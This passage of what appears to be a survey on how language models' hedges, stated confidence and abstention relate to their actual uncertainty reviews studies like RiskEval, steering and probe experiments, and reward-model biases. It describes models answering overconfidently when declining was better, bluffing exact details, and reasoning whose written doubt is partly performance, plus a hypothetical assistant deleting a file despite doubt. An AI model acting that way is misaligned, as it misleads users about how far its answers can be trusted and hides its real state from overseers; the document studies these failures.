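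Poorly placed hedges can lead users to reject a model's correct turns. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges that appeared only on wrong turns in a shared task lowered acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%. In another condition, where only 69% of the hedged turns were wrong, hedges lowered acceptance of correct turns from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong turns also fell, from 57% to 41%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

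Faithfulness can rise without the hedges becoming more distinct. Earlier work found that telling a model it has excellent awareness of its own uncertainty made its wording more faithful by human standards. When Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models, the MICs moved closer together in all four. In Qwen3-32B, their spread fell from 0.17 to 0.12. The shuffle among hedged answers is a good way to detect this problem.

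Developers who already have another measure of confidence should also check whether the hedges or ratings improve it. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that a Gemini model's stated confidence on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.75, but adding it to a score based on the model's reasoning raised that score's AUROC by only 0.002. For a Claude model on a general knowledge test, the gain was 0.112. Software that already uses another measure gains little from a redundant hedge, but the hedge can still help a reader who sees only the answer.

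### Repeating the checks on an unfamiliar task

Training can teach a model where to hedge on one kind of question without teaching it to hedge according to its confidence. The last check therefore uses a task left out of training, preferably one clearly harder or easier than the training questions.

A researcher can work out each hedge's MIC on a familiar task, use it to predict the model's confidence in its answers on a new task, and then repeat the shuffle on the new task alone. If the predictions are good and shuffling lowers the score, the hedges have kept both their meaning and their usefulness. If the predictions are poor but the model is still more confident in answers with "probably" than in those with "possibly", the hedges can show a reader which answers to check first, but not how likely each one is to be right. If shuffling makes no difference, the hedges carry no information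 on the new task, even if they did on the familiar one.

Each hedge needs at least 50 uses on both tasks for this comparison to mean much, though rarer hedges can be grouped with others of similar strength. The same test should also be run on the untrained model. If its hedges shift just as much between the two tasks, the training didn't cause the problem but didn't fix it either.

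## Checking whether the model acts as unsure as it says it is

A hedge can give the reader useful information without affecting what the model does next. For example, an assistant might correctly judge that it is unsure whether it has the right file, then delete the file anyway. To detect this fault, a test has to give the model a choice in which doubt and confidence call for different actions. Most researchers use the simplest such choice, which is whether to answer a question or decline.

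### When a model should decline

Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has a chance *c* of being right, the average score for giving it is:

*c* × 1 − (1 − *c*) × λ = *c*(1 + λ) − λ

Answering is at least as good as declining when its expected score is zero or more, which happens when *c* ≥ λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is about 0.91 for a penalty of ten points and 0.99 for a hundred. A model that is 67% sure and answers anyway under a ten-point penalty has an expected score of 0.67 − 3.30 = −2.63 points, compared with zero for declining.

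When a model declines outside a test, the user usually has to do the work or answer a question. If the scoring subtracts *d* points for declining, the threshold falls to (λ − *d*)/(1 + λ), which is about 0.82 when λ = 10 and *d* = 1.

### Raising the penalty

Wang and colleagues turned this rule into a test called RiskEval in January 2026. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, all since overtaken by newer ones. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In the prompt, the researchers gave the scoring rule, with penalties of up to 100 points, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. They didn't mention the threshold, so the models had to work it out.

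Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models declined. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, which is correct, since a penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. A second prompt told the models to decline if they weren't confident enough, but that made almost no difference.

GPT-5-mini may be a partial exception on Humanity's Last Exam. If it had answered every question under penalties of ten or more, its stated confidence would have been at least 0.24 below the threshold on average. The published average shortfall is 0.16, so it probably declined a fair number of questions or gave replies that the researchers couldn't use. Its results on GPQA Diamond show no such discrepancy.

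The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows how this changed scores on Humanity's Last Exam for four of the models, averaged over penalties of ten or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own choices | Score with the rule |
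|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All ten models scored 0.31 to 0.69 higher with the rule, but none scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. GPT-5-nano came closest, presumably because its stated confidence was so low that the rule withheld nearly all its answers.

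Qwen3-Next, by contrast, acted roughly in line with its stated confidence, but that confidence was far too high. By its own numbers, answering was usually the right choice or close to it, and its average shortfall was only 0.025. The outside rule can fix a model that doesn't act on its stated uncertainty, but an overconfident model needs its stated confidence corrected first. The rule can also hurt an underconfident model. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was right about 96% of the time but stated an average confidence of 0.81, and under high penalties the rule slightly lowered its score.

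Wang and colleagues warn that a model's stated confidence may not be the confidence that drives its choice. A model could say 67% while internally treating the answer as 95% certain. Answering under a ten-point penalty would then be consistent with its internal state, but the stated 67% would be unfaithful to that state and would still mislead the user about how the model would act.

### Whether confidence drives the choice

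Two other studies from 2026 looked for a link between a model's confidence and its choices, and both found one. In the first, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to answer every question, while the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline.

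GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. The probabilities from the first round predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject matter.

To test whether confidence causes the choice, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs. They built a pattern for high confidence and a reversed one for low confidence. Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence.

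This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers made the pattern by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over declining with questions where it only slightly preferred answering. The pattern may therefore partly represent an inclination to answer, and adding such an inclination would change how often the model declines, regardless of its confidence.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) examines what a model's stated confidence measures. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, answered questions and rated their confidence before they were told about the next step. Each model was then shown its answer again and chose between giving it to an imaginary user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right,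 with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The probabilities the models assigned to their chosen options showed no such gap.

A gap like this can arise simply because a model declines whenever its confidence is below some cutoff. Its confidence then predicts its choices perfectly, even if it poorly predicts whether its answers are right. For the four models that don't reason before answering, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the models' choices, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance, with a median of 0.49. So part of these models' stated confidence reflects whether they will stand by an answer, with little relation to whether the answer is right.

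Kumaran also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe read Gemma 4's activations just after it had answered, before it was told that it could decline. This probe predicted whether the model would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe trained to predict whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

This study also has a better steering test. Kumaran built the pattern from high and low stated confidence in the first step, when the model couldn't yet decline, and removed the part that overlapped with the option probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence still made it decline more often. This is good evidence of a causal link, though only for one model and 200 questions.

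I would be cautious about the word "commitment", however.

In both steps, the model judged an answer it had already given, and two judgments of the same answer by the same model tend to share mistakes. If a plausible name sways the model once, it will probably do so again. That alone could make stated confidence match the later choice more closely than it matches whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it is uninformative.

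### Reconciling the results

These findings are compatible because a model can decline the right questions and still decline too few. A model that declines only three questions in a hundred may use its confidence to pick the three it is least sure of, but it still answers far too often when a mistake carries a 100-point penalty. The two studies of confidence mostly tested whether models decline the right questions, while RiskEval tested whether they decline more questions when the penalty for mistakes is higher.

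RiskEval's prompt also encouraged answering by asking for the model's "best answer", whereas Kumaran and colleagues encouraged abstaining. They warned their models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added that "it's better to be safe than sorry".

In another round, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage, so the models didn't have to work out a threshold from a penalty. Higher thresholds made them decline more. If anything, GPT-4o was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%.

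Even an explicit threshold didn't always work. With the original wording, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it decline everything at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions when given the option. The study therefore shows that some models can act on their confidence with the right prompt, but not that models normally do.

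Newer models may be better at this. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026) compares the probabilities that models state with what they do when the prompt sets a threshold for acting. Among models ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, the more capable ones followed their stated probabilities significantly more closely. Many models also required more confidence to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest ones. RiskEval's results may therefore understate how well current models act on their stated confidence, at least when the prompt states the threshold.

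A developer can find out where a particular model fails by giving it the same questions in three ways:

- The prompt states only the penalty.
- The prompt states the threshold as well.
- The model answers first, and a separate prompt then gives the threshold and asks whether to submit the answer.

If the model declines the right questions only when the prompt states the threshold, the software can calculate the threshold and include it. If the model needs the separate step, the software can add it. If all three fail but the stated confidence is well calibrated, the software should make the decision itself. For an assistant that manages files, a wrong deletion might do 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, which puts the threshold at 50/51, or about 98%. If the model's stated confidence is lower, the software should block the deletion and ask the user. Developers can also reward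 declining during training, so that the model relies less on the software.

### Doubt voiced during reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is often full of phrases like "wait" and "maybe it's B". A user may assume from these phrases that the model has not yet settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested this assumption in *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), using multiple-choice questions with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

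They tried to predict each model's final answer from partial reasoning in three ways. A probe read the model's internal activations, a prompt cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and a second language model read the text so far and judged whether the first had settled on an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the beginning, long before it was clear from the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Throughout, the probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence.

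On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, especially for R1, so the written reasoning seems to have helped the model reach its answers. Stopping R1 early also saved more text on the exam questions than on GPQA Diamond. On the exam questions, stopping once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the text and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, keeping the same share of accuracy saved only 50%, even with a lower cutoff of 80%.

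The study also counted the points at which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of the reasoning steps when the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish, and 4.5% otherwise. Boppana and colleagues write that such points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the difference between the two rates is too small to support that. A "wait" is some evidence of real doubt, but R1 also wrote it when its answer was never in question. These points also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. In some tests they tended to come after a change, in others before one, and in others there was no clear pattern.

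Models that choose actions may deliberate more genuinely. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) reports that the average probability of the action a model finally took rose from 0.35 early in its reasoning to 0.92 near the end, and that the preferred action changed six times on average. The rise was almost the same when the analysis covered only the text before the model first mentioned an action as a choice, so someone reading the reasoning could easily miss it.

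Doubt in the reasoning can still help predict errors, even if some of it is for show. SELFDOUBT, the method that Pandey and colleagues published in April 2026, divides the number of hedges by one more than the number of checking phrases. Reasoning with four hedges therefore scores 2 if it has one "let me check" and 1 if it has three. A higher ratio suggests that the model raised doubts without resolving them, and wrong answers tended to have higher ratios. The model's stated confidence predicted errors about as well as the ratio, and combining the two raised the average AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.79. They therefore carry partly different information, so a stated "90%" deserves less trust when it follows a page of unresolved doubts.

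Pandey and colleagues also manually checked the 54 apparent errors among answers whose reasoning contained no hedges. They concluded that only eight were clearly the model's fault, which would raise the accuracy of that group from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they didn't do the same for the answers marked correct, and some of those may have been lucky guesses or matched a faulty answer key, so 96.1% is the safer figure.

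The method depends on each model's writing habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reasoning with no hedges on 53% of questions, while the small Qwen3 4B did so on 4%. If a developer trained a model to write "let me verify" more often, its ratio would fall whether or not it checked anything.

Individual words are a poor guide to a model's confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) searched the reasoning of seven downloadable models for phrases associated with a high or low probability for the chosen answer. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, "perhaps" on its own was associated with lower confidence, but "option perhaps answer" (after the researchers had removed common words) was associated with higher confidence. Many of the phrases most strongly related to confidence had little relation to accuracy.

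Ozaki and colleagues also argue that the phrases cause overconfidence, because telling the models to avoid phrases associated with high confidence improved calibration in most of them. But telling the models to use those phrases also reduced calibration error in five of the seven. Any extra instruction may have had this effect, so the experiment doesn't establish that the words themselves matter.

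Counting hedges is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to check than for working out what a model believed at a given moment. To work out what it believed, a checker who can see and edit the full reasoning can cut it off just after a hedge and have the model answer immediately, repeating this 20 times. If the model wrote "maybe it's B" and then answers B all 20 times, it had probably already settled on B. If the answers are split, the doubt was real, and an unhedged final answer of "B" omits that doubt unless the rest of the reasoning resolved it.

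## Finding where the mismatch comes from

A mismatch between the doubt a language model expresses and its confidence can arise at any of three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Further training turns it into an assistant. The assistant then computes each answer, often after writing out some reasoning. A fix aimed at the wrong stage may do nothing.

### Copying how people hedge

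People write "I'm sure" and "I think" for many reasons besides reporting how confident they are, and a model trained on their text can pick up all of those habits. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) investigated this in *Navigating the Grey Area* after a surprising result. They had added expressions of certainty or doubt to trivia questions, so that a model had to continue from text such as "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's". GPT-3 answered correctly 47% of the time after expressions of doubt but only 40% after expressions of certainty. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which answered correctly 82% of the time after hedges and 79% after boosters.

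To explain this, the researchers searched posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, in a public collection of pretraining text. Phrases like "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while phrases like "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help often wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who knew the answer softened their corrections with "I think you meant to write". The researchers also sampled 100 uses of "100%" and found that 44 came with a negation and only three expressed full certainty.

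A model that copies these habits would hedge where a person would hedge out of politeness, however sure it was of the answer. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiment put the phrases into the prompt and didn't examine the hedges that models write themselves, and the link to Stack Exchange is only a correlation. Imitation also doesn't explain well why some assistants hardly hedge. The Stack Exchange answers contained about four times as many of the doubtful phrases as of the certain ones, so a pure imitator should hedge often.

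If imitation is the cause, the hedging should change with the setting of the question. An evaluator can test this by writing the same question as a forum post, an exam item and a web search, and sampling several answers to each. If the amount of hedging varies between versions but the answers are equally consistent within each one, the model is probably copying how people write in each setting. Finding the same pattern in the pretrained model would be stronger evidence.

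### Rewarding a style

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on preferences. People or other models compare answers to the same request, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. In a common version, a separate reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

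In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues traced overconfidence to preference training. The versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 they tested wrote more hedges than boosters before this training, and the reverse after it. They also had an open reward model score differently worded replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies with boosters 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86.

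The raters whose comparisons were used to train that reward model also disliked doubt, but much more weakly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters favored plain statements rather than expressions of certainty.

This analysis didn't control for whether the answers were right. If hedged answers were wrong more often, raters who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more of them. Their choices wouldn't then reflect a bias against hedging, but a reward model trained on them could still learn that hedges go with bad answers and score a good answer lower for containing one.

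Language models that act as judges can make the same mistake. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five, including GPT-4o, on answers that people had checked for correctness. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and a model's answer, with or without added hedges or boosters. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 90.1% with boosters and only 47.8% with hedges. The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8% of the plain versions and 91.8% of the hedged ones. Hedges also raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on wrong answers from 46.8% to 87.2%, but only because it rejected far more answers, both right and wrong.

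Human judges in that study showed no such bias. They decided whether an answer was correct, whereas the raters in the preference data chose the answer they liked better. People may mark an answer down for expressing doubt mainly when they can't easily check it.

#### When the reward produces too many hedges

The opposite can also happen. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues examined preference data for models that describe images, with answers rated by GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and now old image model, on preferences from GPT-4V's ratings. The table shows the model's hedging on three benchmarks.

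| Benchmark | Hedges before | Hedges after | Answers with a hedge before | Answers with a hedge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

Some of the rise may come from longer answers, since the counts aren't adjusted for length. The list of hedges also includes "slightly" and "relatively", which usually don't weaken a speaker's commitment to a claim. Without those two words, the AMBER count still rises from 1,331 to 2,817.

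Readers can't have learned much from the extra hedges about which descriptions to distrust. After training, 98% of the AMBER descriptions contained a hedge, but only 32.7% contained an invented object, barely down from 35.6% before training.

Newer judges may also favor hedged answers. Liang and colleagues edited 96 answers about images and had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 score both versions. All three gave the edited answers slightly higher scores, with Gemini's average rising from 2.38 to 2.58. But each edit could add hedges, an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image" and a sentence of filler, so it's unclear how much the hedges contributed. A higher score for a hedged mistake may also be fair, since "there appears to be a dog" is a milder error than "there is a dog" when the picture has no dog.

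#### How one mechanism has both effects

Suppose that the reward for an answer has one part for its quality and another for its style:

reward = quality + *b* × amount of hedging

The model can raise its reward by removing hedges if *b* is negative, or by adding them if *b* is positive. The style part doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so the pressure to add or remove hedges is the same for an answer the model gives every time as for one it gives once in five attempts. For hedging to be useful, *b* would have to be positive when confidence is low and negative when it is high.

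The task may determine the sign of *b*. A judge comparing a trivia answer with a reference may treat "I'm not sure" as a failure to answer, while a judge checking a description for invented objects may treat "appears to be" as a sign of care. No experiment here has tested this by giving one judge both tasks.

A developer can test the judge or reward model directly by adding the same hedge to answers the language model repeats reliably and to answers it doesn't. If the hedge raises or lowers the scores of both kinds by about the same amount, the judge or reward model is scoring style. Comparing the language model before and after preference training also helps. If hedging rises or falls equally for stable and unstable answers, that points to the same cause.

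### Grading answers as right or wrong

Pretraining leaves a model unsure of many facts. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove under simplified conditions that a well-calibrated pretrained model will get some such facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

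An assistant could avoid many of these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is RiskEval's scoring rule without the penalty, so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

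The argument is about declining to answer, and it doesn't directly explain why a model would leave out a hedge. A grader that checks only the date gives the same mark to "30 September" and "I'm not certain, but 30 September". Right-or-wrong grading therefore doesn't reward a model for hedging in the right places, but the model would be rewarded for removing hedges only if a judge gave hedged answers lower marks.

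The same grading explains why a hedge might come with an unsupported exact detail. Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than the safer "Sometime in autumn". Suppose a model is 90% sure that a birthday falls in autumn but only 5% sure that it is September 30. If the grader accepts only the exact date, "Sometime in autumn" scores zero, while "September 30" scores 0.05 on average, with or without a hedge. If another part of the training rewards a modest tone, the highest-scoring answer is a hedge followed by a date the model has almost no grounds for.

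The weakest step in the argument is the one from benchmarks to training. Developers care about benchmark scores and probably choose methods that raise them, but we can't tell from a survey of benchmarks what rewards a particular model received. Some evidence suggests that later training makes a model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of right-or-wrong grading from the effects of other rewards used in the same stage.

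A model with this problem will usually give a full answer even when the prompt invites it not to. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A checker can ask for an exact detail several times to see whether the answer changes, then do the same with something less specific, such as the season or the decade. If only the exact answer changes, the model could have given the safer, less specific answer but gave more detail than it could support.

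### Computing confidence separately from wording

A model could also have a usable estimate of its confidence that its wording doesn't reflect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when that estimate forms. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and repeated parts of the work with Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's short answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence.

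The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can reflect the answer but not the request for a confidence rating that follows. Steering those activations toward high or low confidence raised or lowered the rating as intended, while steering one position later had no effect. If the model computed its confidence only on request, steering at the line break should not have changed the rating.

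In another test, the researchers took the activations at the line break after an answer with a low rating and copied them to the line break after an answer with a high rating. The second answer's rating fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying between two answers with high ratings had no comparable effect.

They also blocked the position where the model produces its rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, blocking the link to the line break changed about 21%. The model seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it finishes writing it, then retrieve the result when asked. The effects were partial, so the model may also use other routes.

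The evaluation reflected more than how probable the answer's words had been. Six measures of word probability together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The ratings were still worse than average word probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings of short, unhedged answers. If hedges in prose draw on the same evaluation as those ratings, their position matters. In "I think it was 1961", the model writes the hedge before the year, while in "It was 1961, I think", it can base the hedge on an evaluation of the finished claim. A developer can test this by asking for the hedge before the claim in one run and after it in another. If the later hedges separate right answers from wrong ones better, the model is setting its tone too early.

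#### A direction for sounding unsure

Before a model starts its answer, its activations already contain some information that affects how sure the answer will sound. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for this information in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models. They encouraged the models to express uncertainty and picked out the questions whose answers sounded most and least doubtful. They then averaged the activations at the end of the questions in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Pushing the activations in this direction made the models sound less sure, and pushing them the opposite way made the models sound surer. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two others.

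Ji and colleagues compared tone with actual uncertainty by sampling several answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. The correlation between this spread and the doubt in the wording averaged 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Mistral 7B, 0.32 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. The direction therefore controls how unsure a model sounds, which is only partly related to how much its answers vary.

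Refusals probably make a model's stated doubt and the spread in meaning across its replies look less related than they are. A model that writes "I don't know" every time sounds very doubtful, but its replies all mean the same thing, so their spread is zero. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the questions on PopQA, where the correlation was only 0.05, but 5% on TriviaQA, another trivia set, where it was 0.59. Refusals can't be the only cause, though, because Mistral refused only 6% of the questions in a third set and had a correlation of 0.24.

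The researchers also pushed the models toward doubt when their answers varied more than their wording suggested. On that third set, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that were wrong and confident fell from 40% to 26%. Pushing in a random direction reduced it only to 35%, so the direction mattered. But the push toward doubt also raised refusals from 9% to 20% and lowered correct answers from 51% to 48%. On TriviaQA, the random push worked almost as well as the push toward doubt.

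To find where the mismatch comes from, a checker can compare the hedges in a model's answers, the confidence rating it gives after each answer, and how often its answers agree when the same question is repeated. If the ratings or the agreement separate right answers from wrong ones and the hedges don't, the model has information about its accuracy that its wording leaves out. If none of the three does, training only the wording will do little to help readers find errors, because the model has almost no such information to put into words.

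### Reasoning until the answer looks certain

Written reasoning can also hide doubt before the model states its answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, March 2026) studied this in open models that answer questions about images, from the Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL families. In one example, a model has to measure something in a picture, and its reasoning gradually settles on 3 inches when the right answer is 2. By the time the model gives its final answer, the preceding text already points to 3, so "3" is a very probable next word.

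When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer measures how well the answer fits the reasoning, and it is high whether the reasoning is right or wrong. Welch and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning and found that word probabilities were generally higher with reasoning, even for answers that stayed wrong or became wrong.

On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason raised its accuracy from 64% to 70% but made its answer probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their ranking score, which is 1 when every right answer has a higher probability than every wrong one and 0 when the ranking is random, fell from 0.43 to 0.22. A version of the model trained to reason was right 80% of the time, but its ranking score was 0.01, so its answer probabilities were almost useless for finding mistakes.

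Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning wasn't the cause. To test whether the cause was the answer appearing in the reasoning, the researchers masked every mention of it and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. On a set of general-knowledge questions about images, this raised the ranking score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. The result is less clear for MathVista, where masking random words did a lot of harm, perhaps because it broke the steps of the calculation.

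Two other measures of confidence didn't rise in this systematic way: the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the agreement among ten separate attempts. With reasoning, the ranking score for agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.68 on MathVista but fell from 0.53 to 0.26 on a task of recognising pet breeds.

Welch and colleagues measured probabilities, not hedges, but the same effect could plausibly influence wording. After a page of reasoning that ends in "so it must be 3 inches", a flat statement is the natural continuation, even if the model wavered between 2 and 3 in the first few lines. This may also explain why a model can hedge a date once in an ordinary answer and then treat it as settled.

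A checker who suspects that a model's reasoning has hidden its uncertainty should run the model again from the question alone, because continuing from the finished reasoning will only reproduce its conclusion. If ten new attempts split between 2 and 3 inches, but the probability of "3" after the original reasoning is close to 1, the reasoning has hidden real uncertainty. The wording of the final answer should then reflect that split.

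## Fine-tuning on answers whose hedges match the model's confidence

When a model's answers to a repeated question vary more than its confident wording suggests, a developer can try to fix the wording without changing the answers. The easiest way is to change the prompt. A second model can also rewrite each answer before the user sees it. Fine-tuning takes more work at the start, but afterwards the model writes suitable hedges by itself. None of these methods gives the model new knowledge, so at best they produce the same answers with better hedges.

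### Changing the prompt

Simply asking a model to express uncertainty helps only a little. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tried several such requests on 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even with the best request for each dataset, the models' average cMFG scores were between 0.50 and 0.62.

In the researchers' own method, a strong model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet) writes the system prompt. It works from a master prompt that describes a strategy based on metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. The most successful strategy tells the model that it is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedging language. The researchers generated 20 versions of each prompt so that their results wouldn't depend on a single wording.

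On PopQA, these prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

The hedging advice and the appeal to metacognition each produced most of the gain on their own. GPT-4o-mini scored almost 0.69 with only the hedging advice and 0.72 with only the appeal to metacognition. Liu and colleagues call the appeal crucial, but these results suggest that it isn't essential.

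A score of 0.75 also doesn't show that the hedges are on the answers the model is less sure of, since wording every short answer as having a 50% chance of being right would get the same score. Liu and Cohan found that such a prompt made hedges less distinct in meaning, which is another reason for caution.

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues used cMFG\* to retest the method on small models. The average score over ten datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.63 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.60 to 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B, but accuracy fell by four and three points, respectively. A prompt is still worth trying first, since it takes minutes to test and works with models that a developer can't retrain.

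### Rewriting the answer afterwards

A separate program can insert the hedge instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built one that works in four steps:

1. Estimate the confidence in an answer, for example from how many of 20 sampled answers share its meaning.
2. Adjust the estimate with a formula fitted to questions with known answers, so that 0.8 comes to mean about 80% right.
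3. Search a list of hedges for the five whose usual interpretation is closest to the adjusted estimate.
4. Give those hedges to a language model, which rewrites the answer.

For each hedge, the list records the average and spread of interpretations from three small language models, which stood in for human readers. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against human ratings that Tao and colleagues collected.

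Rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set, when agreement among samples served as the estimate. The tests used five downloadable models, including Gemma 4 31B. When the researchers fitted the formula on one question set and used it on another, the reduction was 30% to 62%. But the three models that rated the hedges for the list also rated the rewritten answers. People may read those answers differently, so researchers need to test the gains with human readers.

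The program is designed for calibration, which can conflict with faithfulness. If a model gives the same answer all 20 times but only 70% of such answers are right, the second step would lower the confidence to 0.7, and the rewritten answer might say "probably". A developer who wants faithful wording can skip the second step and base the hedge on how much the samples agree.

Rewriting also requires 20 samples and another call to a language model for every answer. Fine-tuning moves most of that computation into a single round of training.

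### Training on relabelled answers

Eikema and colleagues, whose John Henderson example opened this account, published a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in October 2025. It turns a model's own answers into training examples:

1. Draw ten answers to a question at random, without any setting that favours the likeliest words.
2. Compare each answer with the other nine, and take the share that don't contradict it as its confidence.
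3. Look up a hedge for that confidence in a fixed table.
4. Add the hedge to the answer. Either a small language model weaves it into the sentence, or a template puts it at the end.
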